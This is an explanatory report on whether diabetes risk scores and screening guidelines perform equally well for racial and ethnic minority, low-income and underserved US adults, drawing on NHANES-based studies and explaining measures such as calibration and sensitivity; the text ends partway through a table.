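# Do diabetes risk-screening models work equally well for minority and underserved groups?

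## Diabetes risk screening and how its accuracy is measured

Diabetes risk screening means estimating how likely someone without a diabetes diagnosis is to have or develop the disease, and advising people at higher risk to have a blood test. The tools include short home questionnaires, clinical guidelines and statistical models that run on medical records. Researchers built many of them on mostly White populations, or on the records of people who already see doctors, so it is uncertain whether they work equally well for racial and ethnic minorities, people on low incomes and people with little access to care. The answer also depends on the measure of accuracy, since a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

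### Type 2 diabetes and undiagnosed cases

Diabetes is a disease in which blood glucose (sugar) stays too high. Type 2 diabetes accounts for 90–95% of diagnosed cases in adults. It develops when the body cannot properly use insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 40.1 million Americans have some type of diabetes. CDC's *A U.S. Report Card* (2026) reports that more than one in four adults with diabetes do not know they have it. It lists blindness, kidney failure, heart disease, stroke and the loss of toes, feet or legs among the complications.

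Doctors diagnose diabetes mainly with two blood tests. HbA1c reflects average glucose over about three months, and a result of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes. Fasting plasma glucose is measured after at least eight hours without food, and the cut-off is 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Prediabetes is an HbA1c of 5.7–6.4% or a fasting glucose of 100–125 mg/dL. Up to half of people with prediabetes develop type 2 diabetes within five years, according to Formagini, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Prediabetes prevalence and awareness by race, ethnicity, and educational attainment*. The two tests often disagree. About 38% of US adults have prediabetes by at least one test, but only about 11% by both, according to CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*. Some studies add a third test, which measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink.

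People have undiagnosed diabetes if a blood test shows they have the disease but no doctor has told them so. Screening aims to find these people, because effective treatment cannot start until they are diagnosed. The best US estimates come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews a national sample and tests their blood. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports that 4.5% of adults had undiagnosed diabetes and 11.3% had diagnosed diabetes in the survey round from August 2021 to August 2023. It gives figures by age, weight and education but not by race.

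In the CDC report, 2.7% of White adults, 4.4% of Hispanic adults, 4.7% of Black adults and 5.4% of Asian adults had undiagnosed diabetes between January 2017 and March 2020. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the sample) runs from 1.7% to 4.2% for White adults and from 3.5% to 8.3% for Asian adults. Pooling several survey rounds narrows the intervals. *Prevalence and Age at Diagnosis of Risk Factors* (Horn, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study of who faces severe illness from a respiratory virus, combined data from 2011 to March 2020. Undiagnosed diabetes affected 3.0% of White adults and 5.0–5.1% of Hispanic, Black and Asian adults, a statistically significant difference. The gap by income was at least as large, with 2.3% of adults affected at incomes of five or more times the poverty level, compared with 4.9–5.0% below twice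 that level.

Adults with undiagnosed diabetes are more likely to be uninsured than those with a diagnosis. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* (Hu, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that 15% of adults with undiagnosed diabetes surveyed between 2017 and 2023 had no health insurance, compared with 5.5% of those with a diagnosis. Combining those shares with the study's 2021–2023 prevalence gives a rough estimate that about half of uninsured adults with diabetes do not know they have it, compared with about a quarter of insured ones. *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes* (Mahoney, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), which used earlier survey rounds covering 13,029 adults aged 18 to 64, also linked insurance to lower odds of both undiagnosed prediabetes and undiagnosed diabetes. Most people with undiagnosed diabetes are still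 insured, and about half are White, because those groups are so large.

All these percentages rest on a single round of testing, whereas clinical practice calls for a confirming test. *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022) recalculated the national figures under stricter definitions. When both HbA1c and fasting glucose had to be high, 1.23% of adults had undiagnosed diabetes, and undiagnosed cases fell to 9.5% of all diabetes. A looser definition, which allowed for day-to-day variation in the tests, gave 2.53% of adults and 17.8% of cases. Groups still differed under these definitions. Among people with diabetes, the undiagnosed share was highest in Asian Americans and in people without access to care, at 23% to 61%. Access to care meant insurance, a usual place of care or a recent visit (medwireNews, 2022).

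### The tools

The best-known questionnaire in the United States is the Prediabetes Risk Test (PRT), which CDC and the American Diabetes Association both publish. The printed version, CDC's *Prediabetes Risk Test* (2020), has seven questions scored in points, and a total of 5 or more means high risk. As a hypothetical example, a 47-year-old woman is 5 feet 4 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds. Her sister has diabetes, she exercises, and she has never been diagnosed with high blood pressure or gestational diabetes, the form that arises in pregnancy.

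| Question | Possible points | Her answer | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 40: 0; 40–49: 1; 50–59: 2; 60 or older: 3 | 47 | 1 |
| Sex | man 1, woman 0 | woman | 0 |
| Gestational diabetes diagnosis | yes 1, no 0 | no | 0 |
| Parent or sibling with diabetes | yes 1, no 0 | yes | 1 |
| High blood pressure diagnosis | yes 1, no 0 | no | 0 |
| Physically active | yes 0, no 1 | yes | 0 |
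| Weight for height | 0 to 3 | 180 lb at 5'4" | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **4** |

She gets 2 points for weight because CDC's *Prediabetes Risk Test* gives that score to people of her height who weigh 174 to 231 pounds. Her total of 4 is one point below the high-risk cutoff. The online version, CDC's *Could You Have Prediabetes?*, would show the message "Keep up the good work!" with her low-risk result.

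Suppose, though, that she has high blood pressure but has not been diagnosed because she has not seen a doctor in years. A diagnosis would raise her score to 5 points, and she would be advised to get a blood test. The questions on blood pressure and gestational diabetes depend on a doctor's diagnosis, so two women with the same health conditions can get different scores because only one of them has regular care.

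The online form includes a question on race or ethnicity, but CDC explains that the answer affects the score only for Asian Americans, through body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). They have a higher risk at lower weights, about 15 pounds lower according to the note on CDC's *Prediabetes Risk Test*. A Black or Hispanic person gets the same score as a White person who answers the other questions the same way.

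Guideline rules don't use a risk score. The American Diabetes Association recommends testing everyone from age 35 (45 until 2022). Younger adults qualify if they have overweight or obesity and at least one other risk factor, such as high blood pressure, physical inactivity or a family history of diabetes. Minority race or ethnicity also counts as a risk factor (O'Brien, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical performance and health equity implications*), so an overweight Hispanic man of 25 qualifies without any other, while a White man of the same age and weight needs one. The BMI cut-off for overweight is 23 for Asian Americans and 25 for everyone else. The invented woman qualifies on age alone, although the PRT puts her at low risk.

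Regression and machine-learning models turn a person's measurements into a probability. In logistic regression, the most common form, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are inputs such as age or BMI, and the b's are weights that developers estimate from people whose outcomes they know. Points questionnaires are often simplified regressions, with the weights rounded so that anyone can add them up. Machine-learning methods don't assume that effects add, and they can pick up more complicated patterns. *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* analyzed NHANES data on 11,815 people, and its inputs included race, education, marital status and income.

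A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. In that study, the label came from blood tests given to survey participants. Models trained on medical records usually rely on recorded diagnoses instead, which exist only if someone ordered a test. If doctors test one group less often, the label is wrong more often for that group, which is called label bias.

These tools can be diagnostic or prognostic. A diagnostic model, such as the PRT, estimates the chance that a person has the disease now. A prognostic model estimates the chance that a person will develop it within a set time. The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score, for example, is an eight-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 26, that predicts risk over ten years. According to *Factors Affecting the Risk of Diabetes Development among Brazilian Residents in Japan*, about 1 in 100 people who score below 7 develop diabetes, compared with about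 1 in 2 who score above 20. Researchers can check a diagnostic model with one blood test per person, but they have to follow the same people for years to check a prognostic model properly. This is one reason good evidence on prognostic models in minority groups is scarcer.

### Measures of accuracy

An imagined group of 1,000 adults without a diabetes diagnosis, 50 of whom have the disease, illustrates most of the measures. That proportion is close to the national rate.

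**Sensitivity** is the share of cases that a tool flags. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%.

**Specificity** is the share of non-cases that a tool does not flag. If it does not flag 570 of the other 950 people, its specificity is 60%. The tool has then flagged 420 people, of whom 40, or 9.5%, have diabetes. This percentage is the positive predictive value, and it falls when the disease is rare. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 83.1% of adults without diagnosed diabetes qualify for testing under the American Diabetes Association's rule. The rule catches 95.0% of people with prediabetes or diabetes, but its specificity is only 27.1%. Both of these accuracy figures count prediabetes as a case, so they are not directly comparable with figures for a tool that screens for diabetes alone.

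**The screening threshold** is the predicted risk, or the number of points, above which a tool leads to a blood test. Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Suppose that a lower threshold in the same group flags 46 of the 50 cases but does not flag 380 of the 950 others. Sensitivity rises to 92%, specificity falls to 40%, and the number of blood tests grows from 420 to 616. Two tools with different sensitivities may therefore differ only in their thresholds.

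**Discrimination** is a model's ability to rank cases above non-cases, whatever the threshold. The usual statistic is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. If two cases score 7 and 4 points and three non-cases score 5, 3 and 2, the case scores higher in five of the six pairs of a case and a non-case, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

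**Calibration** is how closely predicted risk matches the rate researchers observe. If a model gives 200 people a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should have diabetes. If 30 do, the model underestimates risk for people like them.

**The expected-to-observed ratio** summarizes calibration in one number, the average predicted risk divided by the observed rate. A model that predicts 60 cases among the 1,000 adults, when there are 50, has a ratio of 1.2, so it overestimates risk by 20%. A model with a ratio of 1 can still be poorly calibrated, because overestimates for some people can cancel underestimates for others.

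A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Doubling every predicted risk would double the expected-to-observed ratio but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The way the machine-learning study selected its sample could cause this kind of error. The study counted a person as having diabetes if any one of three tests was positive, even if the other results were missing, but required three normal results to count a person as free of it. As a result, 19% of the sample had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with about 5% of US adults without a diagnosis. A model trained on such a sample without any adjustment would give ordinary adults risks that were far too high, even if it ranked them well. Recalibration corrects this by adjusting the predicted risks to match observed rates, without rebuilding the model.

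To compare groups, researchers calculate each measure separately within each group. A score that is well calibrated in two groups can still differ in sensitivity and specificity between them when their rates of disease differ.

### Whose data the scores came from

Three scores appear often in research on race and diabetes prediction: the PRT, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score and the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC) model. The Framingham score came from a study of the children of participants in a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and the ARIC model from a heart study in four US communities. The inputs given below for these two models come from *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023).

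| | Framingham Offspring | ARIC | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | diabetes within 8 years | diabetes within 9 years | prediabetes or diabetes now |
| People behind it | 99% White | 85% White, 15% Black | national survey sample |
| Blood measures | fasting glucose, HDL cholesterol, triglycerides | fasting glucose, HDL cholesterol, triglycerides | none |
| Other inputs | sex, BMI, family history, blood pressure, blood pressure medication | age, race, family history, systolic blood pressure, waist, height | age, sex, weight for height, family history, high blood pressure, physical activity, gestational diabetes |

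ARIC is race-aware, meaning it takes a person's race as an input. Framingham is race-unaware, and so is the PRT apart from its BMI adjustment for Asian Americans. Framingham and ARIC both require a fasting blood sample, so neither can help find people who never have laboratory tests.

The developers of the PRT used NHANES data from 1999–2004, then tested the score on the 2005–2006 survey, on ARIC and on the Cardiovascular Health Study, which followed older adults. *Evaluation of Major Online Diabetes Risk Calculators and Computerized Predictive Models* reports an AUC for diabetes of 0.83 in the 2005–2006 survey and 0.74 in the other two studies. The participants' ages probably explain part of the drop. Age is one of the strongest predictors of diabetes, and ranking people by risk is harder when they are all middle-aged or older. A tool can likewise look worse in one racial group than in another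 merely because ages vary less in that group.

Published descriptions of the PRT also differ. The online form gives a score out of 10, but the evaluation of online calculators gives a maximum of 11, the sum of all the points on the form, although no one can get both the point for being a man and the point for gestational diabetes. Cronjé and colleagues used a version that ran from −1 to 9 and included waist circumference but not gestational diabetes. Results for the PRT therefore do not always apply to the form people use today.

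A score developed on a national sample can still fit some groups poorly. Developers choose a model's weights to minimise error over the whole sample, and the largest group contributes most of that error. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people with identical measurements, 850 belong to a majority group with a true risk of 6% and 150 to a minority group with a true risk of 12%. The majority would have 51 cases and the minority 18, for a total of 69. A race-unaware model cannot distinguish the groups, so its best estimate is 6.9% for everyone. Its expected-to-observed ratio is exactly 1 overall, but it modestly overestimates risk in the majority (a ratio of 1.15) and underestimates it by over two-fifths in the minority (about 0.58).

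Adding race as an input lets a model raise or lower its risk estimate for a whole group. ARIC, for example, raises it for Black people. The other weights usually stay the same for everyone, so if BMI or age relates to diabetes differently in a smaller group, the shared weight will mostly reflect the larger group. Age is a plausible example, because the PRT gives no age points to anyone under 40. Yet a diabetes diagnosis before the age of 35 is nearly twice as common among Asian, Black and Hispanic adults as among White adults, according to research that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

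NHANES recruits extra participants from minority groups, which makes estimates for those groups more reliable. But analysts who want national figures then weight each group back to its share of the population, so the majority again has the most influence on the fitted model. How much these effects distort predictions has to be measured. In national data, all three scores overestimated diabetes risk for White adults. For Black adults, two scores overestimated it by less, and Framingham underestimated it.

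### How studies record race, income and access to care

Almost all of this research relies on self-reported information. NHANES analyses usually sort people into non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic Black, non-Hispanic Asian and Hispanic groups. O'Brien and colleagues left out American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander participants because there were too few of them, and Formagini and colleagues dropped everyone in the "other race" category, including multiracial people. *Telemedicine Use Among Adults With and Without Diagnosed Prediabetes or Diabetes*, which used a different national interview survey, merged Asian, American Indian and multiracial people into one "other" group. These choices leave out or obscure some of the people at greatest risk, since American Indian and Alaska Native adults have the highest rate of diagnosed diabetes of any group, 15.7%, according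 to the American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*.

Broad categories also combine groups with very different diabetes rates. In the same statistics, diagnosed diabetes ranges from 6.1% among Korean Americans to 12.2% among Filipino Americans, and from 5.0% among adults of South American origin to 13.3% among Puerto Ricans. A score could overestimate risk for one of these groups, underestimate it for another and still look accurate for "Asian" or "Hispanic" adults as a whole. Country of birth also matters. In Hu and colleagues' sample, 27% of adults with undiagnosed diabetes were born outside the United States, compared with 20% of adults without diabetes.

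NHANES measures income as the ratio of a family's income to the federal poverty guideline for a family of that size, so a family with $45,000 and a guideline of $30,000 has a ratio of 1.5. The survey caps the ratio at 5, and the ratio doesn't reflect savings, debt or local prices. Researchers then group the ratios into bands, and the choice of cut points can hide a difference between income groups. Hu and colleagues, whose top band started at twice the poverty level, found that 13% of adults with undiagnosed diabetes were below the poverty line, the same share as among adults without diabetes. Horn and colleagues used six bands and found that undiagnosed diabetes was about twice as common below twice the poverty level as in the highest band. Income was missing for about 13% of the people in Hu and colleagues' 2017–2023 sample.

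Access to care has three parts: insurance, a usual place of care, and timely, affordable care. Surveys measure the first two more often than the third. Among adults who qualify for screening under the American Diabetes Association's rule, O'Brien and colleagues found that 61.4% of Hispanic men and 89.5% of White men had insurance, and 62.4% and 82.1%, respectively, had a usual source of care. But asking whether people have insurance does not show how high their deductibles are, how long they wait or whether anyone at the clinic speaks their language. A "usual place" can also be a hospital emergency room. Horn and colleagues could not separate emergency rooms from doctors' offices in the 2017–March 2020 data because that survey round had no question about the type of place.

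NHANES covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. Samples of the groups it does cover can also be small. Hu and colleagues' sample for 2017–2023 contained 429 adults with undiagnosed diabetes, of whom 17 were Asian. An estimate of a tool's sensitivity for Asian adults in that sample would be based on those 17 people, so a single missed case would change it by about six percentage points. Dividing them further by income or insurance would leave very few people in each group.

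## Risk scores and screening rules checked against a US national survey

NHANES tests the blood even of people who rarely see a doctor, so researchers can use it to check screening tools on people clinics miss. Cronjé and colleagues used it to compare predictions from the PRT, Framingham and ARIC risk scores with national rates of new diabetes. How closely the predictions matched those rates differed between White and Black adults, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Two other teams used the survey to study screening rules. The American Diabetes Association's rule covers nearly all cases in every racial group, but only about half of the people it covers have had a recent test.

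### Three scores against national rates of new cases

Cronjé and colleagues started with the 62,160 people who took part in NHANES between 1999 and 2010. They kept those who had given a fasting blood sample, which the Framingham and ARIC models both require, and removed people under 18, people with diagnosed diabetes and people who did not describe themselves as non-Hispanic White or non-Hispanic Black. That left 9,987 adults across six two-year survey rounds, 8,674 White and 1,313 Black. No round had more than 241 Black participants, and the study did not include Hispanic or Asian adults.

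NHANES interviews new people in each round and does not follow them, so nobody knows which of the 9,987 participants later developed diabetes. The researchers instead compared predicted and actual rates for each racial group. For each round, they averaged the group's predicted risks, using the survey's weights to represent the national population. They compared this average with the share of the group who developed diabetes over the next eight years (nine for ARIC), calculated by adding up the yearly rates of new cases in CDC's US Diabetes Surveillance System.

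In the 1999 round, for example, Framingham predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes by 2007. The national figures were 5% and 8%, so the expected-to-observed ratio was 1.4 for White adults and 0.75 for Black adults. The score wrongly ranked White adults as the higher-risk group. For ARIC and the PRT, the paper gives ratios averaged over all six rounds.

| | White adults | Black adults | White ratio ÷ Black ratio |
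|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, 1999 round | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| ARIC, average of six rounds | 2.31 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| PRT, average of six rounds | 9.51 | 5.05 | 1.88 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is almost the same for all three scores, and simple arithmetic explains most of that. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

(predicted for White ÷ predicted for Black) × (observed for Black ÷ observed for White)

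For Framingham in 1999, this is 7/6 × 8/5, or 1.17 × 1.6. The larger factor comes from the national statistics and is the same for all three scores. An error in the national rates would therefore shift all three in the same direction by about the same amount, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The smaller factor does come from the scores, none of which gave Black adults a higher average risk than White adults, although Black adults develop diabetes more often. Most of the inputs should have raised the predictions for Black participants, who had a higher average BMI (29.1 against 26.9 in the first round), higher systolic blood pressure and more family history of diabetes in every round. But their triglycerides, a type of blood fat, were much lower (1.1 millimoles per litre against 1.6 in the first round), which lowers the risk predicted by Framingham and ARIC.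 Black participants were also about five years younger, which lowers their scores on ARIC and the PRT. ARIC directly adds to the predicted risk for Black adults, but not by enough to offset their lower triglycerides and younger age.

Cronjé and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call only suggestive. The three scores include almost nothing about education, income or access to care, which may protect White adults from diabetes in ways that blood tests and body measurements do not show. In most survey rounds, 83–86% of White participants and 62–72% of Black participants had finished high school. The study did not test whether adding such information to the scores would close the gap.

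The PRT also ranked individuals differently from the two prognostic models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.56 for the PRT and ARIC, and 0.39 for the PRT and Framingham. A clinic that switched from one score to another would therefore send a noticeably different set of people for testing, even if the total number stayed the same.

### How far to trust the comparison

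The PRT's ratios of 9.51 and 5.05 mean little on their own. The PRT gives points rather than a probability, so the researchers treated the share of people who scored 5 or more, about half of the population, as if it were a predicted risk. They compared it with the share who developed diabetes over eight years. But the test is meant to find people who have prediabetes or diabetes now. About 38% of US adults have prediabetes, so even a perfect test for it would flag more than seven times the 5% of White adults who developed diabetes. Cronjé and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some overestimation for this reason. To judge whether the PRT works equally well for Black and White adults, researchers would need to compare each person's score with a blood test taken the same day. NHANES has the data for that, but this study did not make the comparison.

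Age is a more serious problem because it affects the racial comparison itself. The paper describes the national rates as age-adjusted, meaning that they estimate what each group's rate would be if it had a standard mix of ages. The paper does not describe a matching adjustment to the predictions, which reflect the participants' real ages. Black participants were between 4.7 and 6.0 years younger than White participants, depending on the round. The study therefore seems to compare the predicted risk of a fairly young group of Black adults with an observed rate adjusted to an older mix of ages.

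To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that 60% of Black adults and 45% of White adults are under 45, which would make Black adults four or five years younger on average. Suppose also that the standard population is half under 45 and half older.

| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year risk, under 45 | 4% | 2.5% |
| Eight-year risk, 45 or older | 12% | 7.5% |
| Real risk at the group's own ages | 7.2% | 5.25% |
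| Age-adjusted risk | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Ratio for a perfect score | 0.90 | 1.05 |

A perfect score would predict the real risks, 7.2% for Black adults and 5.25% for White adults. But it would appear to underestimate risk by 10% for Black adults and overestimate it by 5% for White adults when compared with the age-adjusted rates. The ratio of predicted to observed risk would then be 1.17 times as high for White adults as for Black adults. If age adjustment had this large an effect in the real data, removing it would reduce Framingham's gap in 1999 from 1.87 to about 1.6. The score would still underestimate risk for Black adults, with a ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.75. So age adjustment probably exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

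Accounting for undiagnosed diabetes would have the opposite effect, because the national rates count only people whom a doctor has diagnosed. Cronjé and colleagues recognize that this could distort the comparison if doctors find cases more often in one group, but consider it a minor concern because they saw no such difference in national data. Other analyses of NHANES do show a difference. Among adults with diabetes in the 2011–2018 surveys, 22.8% of Black adults and 12.5% of White adults had not received a diagnosis, according to *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022), a research summary from the American College of Physicians. If the same shares of new cases were missing from the national rates, the true figures for 1999–2007 would be about 10.4% for Black adults and 5.7% for White adults, rather than 8% and 5%. Framingham's gap would then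 grow from 1.87 to about 2.1. This calculation is rough, since doctors eventually diagnose many of the missing cases.

The researchers excluded people with diagnosed diabetes but kept people with undiagnosed diabetes, which a blood sample would have revealed. Framingham and ARIC both use fasting glucose, so they predict very high risks for these people. If 3% of the sample had undiagnosed diabetes and a model predicted an 80% risk for each of them, they would add 2.4 percentage points to the average prediction, almost half the rate that national statistics recorded for White adults. Some of them would be diagnosed within the eight or nine years and count as new cases, but the rest would only inflate the prediction. This may be one reason ARIC appeared to predict more than twice the actual risk for White adults.

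Limitations in the survey data add further uncertainty. Fasting glucose, one of the most important inputs, was missing for 6–15% of Black participants and 4–6% of White participants, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. Framingham and ARIC use parental history of diabetes, but the survey data only allowed a broader count of relatives, which makes the predictions too high for both groups. The survey also changed its family history question in 2005. The share of White participants with an affected relative fell from 45.5% in one round to 34.7% in the next, so some of the change in predicted risk between rounds comes from the new wording.

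The ratios also depend on when the surveys were done, so they are unsuitable as correction factors for patients today. Cronjé and colleagues noted that new cases peaked in 2008 and then declined, but CDC data released in November 2026 show that the rate of new cases among US adults rose from 2020 through 2025, as Newsroom America reported. A score that overestimates risk when new cases are falling will overestimate it less when they are rising.

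There is fairly good evidence that these scores favour White adults in relative terms, since a substantial gap remains after rough corrections for age and undiagnosed cases, though its exact size is uncertain. Because the study compares averages, it can't be used to assess the scores' discrimination, sensitivity or specificity in either group.

### The Task Force rule

US doctors use guideline rules as well as risk scores. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care from A down, recommends a blood test for adults aged 35 to 70 who have a BMI of 25 or more and no symptoms. This recommendation, in *Screening for Prediabetes and Type 2 Diabetes* (2021), has a B grade. Most insurers must cover services graded A or B without a copay, as AcademyHealth explains in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

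The rule is the same for every racial group, but the accompanying advice is to consider testing before age 35 in American Indian, Alaska Native, Asian American, Black, Hispanic, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and in anyone with a family history of diabetes or a history of gestational diabetes or polycystic ovarian syndrome. For Asian Americans, the suggested BMI cut-off is 23. The advice gives no starting age for earlier testing, so doctors who follow it have to choose one.

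The previous version, from 2015, started at age 40. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening* examined how it worked in community health centers. The criteria covered 54.5% of White patients who developed dysglycemia (prediabetes or diabetes), 50.3% of Black patients and only 37.7% of Hispanic patients. More of the minority patients had developed it before 40 or at a normal weight, which put them outside the criteria. The study could count only the cases that the clinics detected, so if doctors tested eligible patients more often than others, the true coverage was lower in every group.

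The 2021 change should have helped patients in their late thirties, but it did not extend screening to people at a normal weight. Some public commenters asked the USPSTF to include all adults, or everyone with any risk factor. The USPSTF replied that the available evidence best supports starting at 35. It also revised the text to attribute racial differences in diabetes to social rather than biological factors.

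The panel's evidence that screening helps is indirect. It found two randomized trials of screening, and neither showed fewer deaths over about ten years. The case for testing rests mainly on the benefits of treatment after a positive result. In 23 trials, programmes to improve diet and exercise reduced progression from prediabetes to diabetes by 22% on average. In the largest US programme, the effect did not differ by race after three years, according to the USPSTF. Finding cases equally well across racial groups would matter because the people found seem to benefit about equally from treatment.

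The 2021 rule is still current. The Task Force met on November 19 and 20, 2026, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, and diabetes was not among the topics AcademyHealth listed. At that meeting, some members objected that federal health officials had removed references to race and ethnicity from a recommendation on cervical cancer screening. The officials described the changes as editorial. If a future revision of the diabetes rule also removed such references, the advice to consider earlier testing for minority patients would be most affected.

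### The BMI and age at which risk is equal

A single cut-off applies the same rule to everyone, but a White adult and a Black adult who are both 35 with a BMI of 25 do not have the same risk of diabetes. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) calculated how far the cut-offs would have to move to make the risks equal. They used NHANES data from 2011 to 2018 on 19,335 adults aged 18 to 70, including 6,319 White, 4,998 Hispanic, 4,597 Black and 2,658 Asian adults.

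The researchers first fitted a logistic regression to estimate the prevalence of diabetes in each group at different BMIs. Among White adults at the Task Force's threshold, age 35 and a BMI of 25, the estimated prevalence was 1.4%. They then looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each other group had the same prevalence. They also held the BMI cut-off at 25 and looked for an equivalent starting age.

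| | Diabetes at age 35, BMI 25 | Equivalent BMI at age 35 (range) | Equivalent starting age at BMI 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 (below 18.5 to 24) | 25 |
| Black | 3.5% | below 18.5 (below 18.5 to 23) | 21 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 (below 18.5 to 23) | 23 |

At 5 feet 4 inches, a BMI of 25 is about 146 pounds, a BMI of 20 is 117 pounds and a BMI of 18.5 is 108 pounds. Because anyone below 18.5 counts as underweight, the result nearly removes the weight requirement for Black and Hispanic adults aged 35 or older. The starting ages come from ACP, which also reports diabetes rates among people whom the Task Force rule excludes by weight. Among normal-weight adults aged 35 to 70, diabetes affected 3.5% of White adults, 7.0% of Hispanic adults who were not Mexican American, 10.0% of Black adults, 12.2% of Mexican Americans and 13.0% of Asian Americans.

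The equivalent BMIs are much less certain than the differences in prevalence, because a small change in how steeply risk rises with weight moves the cut-off a long way. At age 35 and a BMI of 25, the odds of diabetes are about 2.6 times as high for Black adults as for White adults. If the odds grew by 10% with each BMI point, a Black adult with a BMI of about 15 would have the same odds as a White adult with a BMI of 25. If they grew by 20%, the equivalent BMI would be 20. The ranges in the table show this uncertainty. The evidence supports a cut-off below 25 for all three groups, but it is not precise enough to distinguish 18.5 from 23 for Black adults, for example.

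The method also counts diabetes that has already been diagnosed, whereas screening looks for undiagnosed cases. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. ACP reports that 12.5% of White, 22.8% of Black and 27.6% of Asian adults with diabetes are undiagnosed. If those shares apply to 35-year-olds, testing people of that age with a BMI of 25 would find one undiagnosed case for about every 570 White adults, 125 Black adults and 95 Asian adults tested. These numbers are approximate because the shares come from a wider age range.

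Another limit is the use of broad racial categories, which Aggarwal and colleagues say their sample was too small to subdivide. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* covered enough people to compare Asian groups. Its sample of Northern California health plan members aged 45 to 64 included 38,766 Filipino, 33,263 Chinese and 17,959 South Asian adults. Diabetes was more common in the Asian groups than in White members in every weight category, and Filipino and South Asian members had the highest rates. A single cut-off of 20 for all Asian Americans would therefore suit some of these groups better than others. All the members had insurance, so the study does not show how these groups compare among uninsured people.

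An editorial accompanying the study by Aggarwal and colleagues urged the Task Force to build differences in risk into its diabetes rule, as it does for some other diseases. The objection is that sorting patients by race may lead doctors to treat a social category as a biological one, and the Task Force itself attributes the disparities to social causes. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to include race as an input to a risk score.

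### A rule that covers almost everyone

The American Diabetes Association's rule avoids most of this problem by testing more people, since it has no weight requirement from age 35 and counts minority race or ethnicity as a risk factor in younger adults. The table illustrates the effect with invented people who have no risk factors beyond those listed. The last column applies the thresholds that Aggarwal and colleagues calculated.

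| | American Diabetes Association | Task Force | Equal-prevalence thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman, 36, BMI 22 | test | no test | test |
| Asian woman, 40, BMI 21 | test | no test | test |
| Hispanic man, 28, BMI 27 | test | doctor should consider it | test |
| White man, 28, BMI 27 | no test | no test | no test |
| White man, 36, BMI 22 | test | no test | no test |

The Association's rule includes everyone in this table whom the equal-prevalence thresholds would include, plus the lean White man. It also covers young minority adults with overweight earlier, from age 18, while the thresholds cover them starting between 21 and 25.

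O'Brien and colleagues applied the rule to 5,287 adults without diagnosed diabetes from the NHANES rounds between 2015 and March 2020, then checked whether either fasting glucose or HbA1c showed prediabetes or diabetes. Under the rule, 83.1% of adults qualified, equivalent to about 179 million people. Sensitivity was 95.0% overall and varied little by race, at 94.3% for Black adults, 94.6% for White adults, 95.5% for Hispanic adults and 98.0% for Asian adults. Specificity was 27.1% overall and ranged from 21.1% for Hispanic adults to 29.9% for White adults. Neither difference was statistically significant.

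These figures are weaker evidence about fairness than they seem. A lottery that picked 83.1% of adults at random for a blood test would pick 83.1% of the people with prediabetes or diabetes in every racial group. Its sensitivity would be the same for every group, and so would its specificity, at 16.9%, yet it would contain no information about anyone's risk. The closer a rule comes to including everybody, the less its sensitivity can differ between groups, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%.

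The Association's rule is only modestly better than choosing adults at random. The published figures imply that about 46% of adults without diagnosed diabetes have prediabetes or undiagnosed diabetes. Among those the rule selects, 52.5% do. Among 1,000 adults without diagnosed diabetes, the rule would select about 437 of the 460 who have one of the conditions and 394 of the 540 who have neither.

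Differences appear when the results are split by sex.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible adults who had a glucose test in the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 97.9% | 12.9% | 51.3% |
| Black men | 89.6% | 24.9% | 49.2% |
| Hispanic men | 94.7% | 20.2% | 43.8% |
| White men | 91.4% | 34.4% | 55.1% |
| Asian women | 98.1% | 29.5% | 56.1% |
| Black women | 98.3% | 22.5% | 61.1% |
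| Hispanic women | 96.5% | 21.8% | 58.0% |
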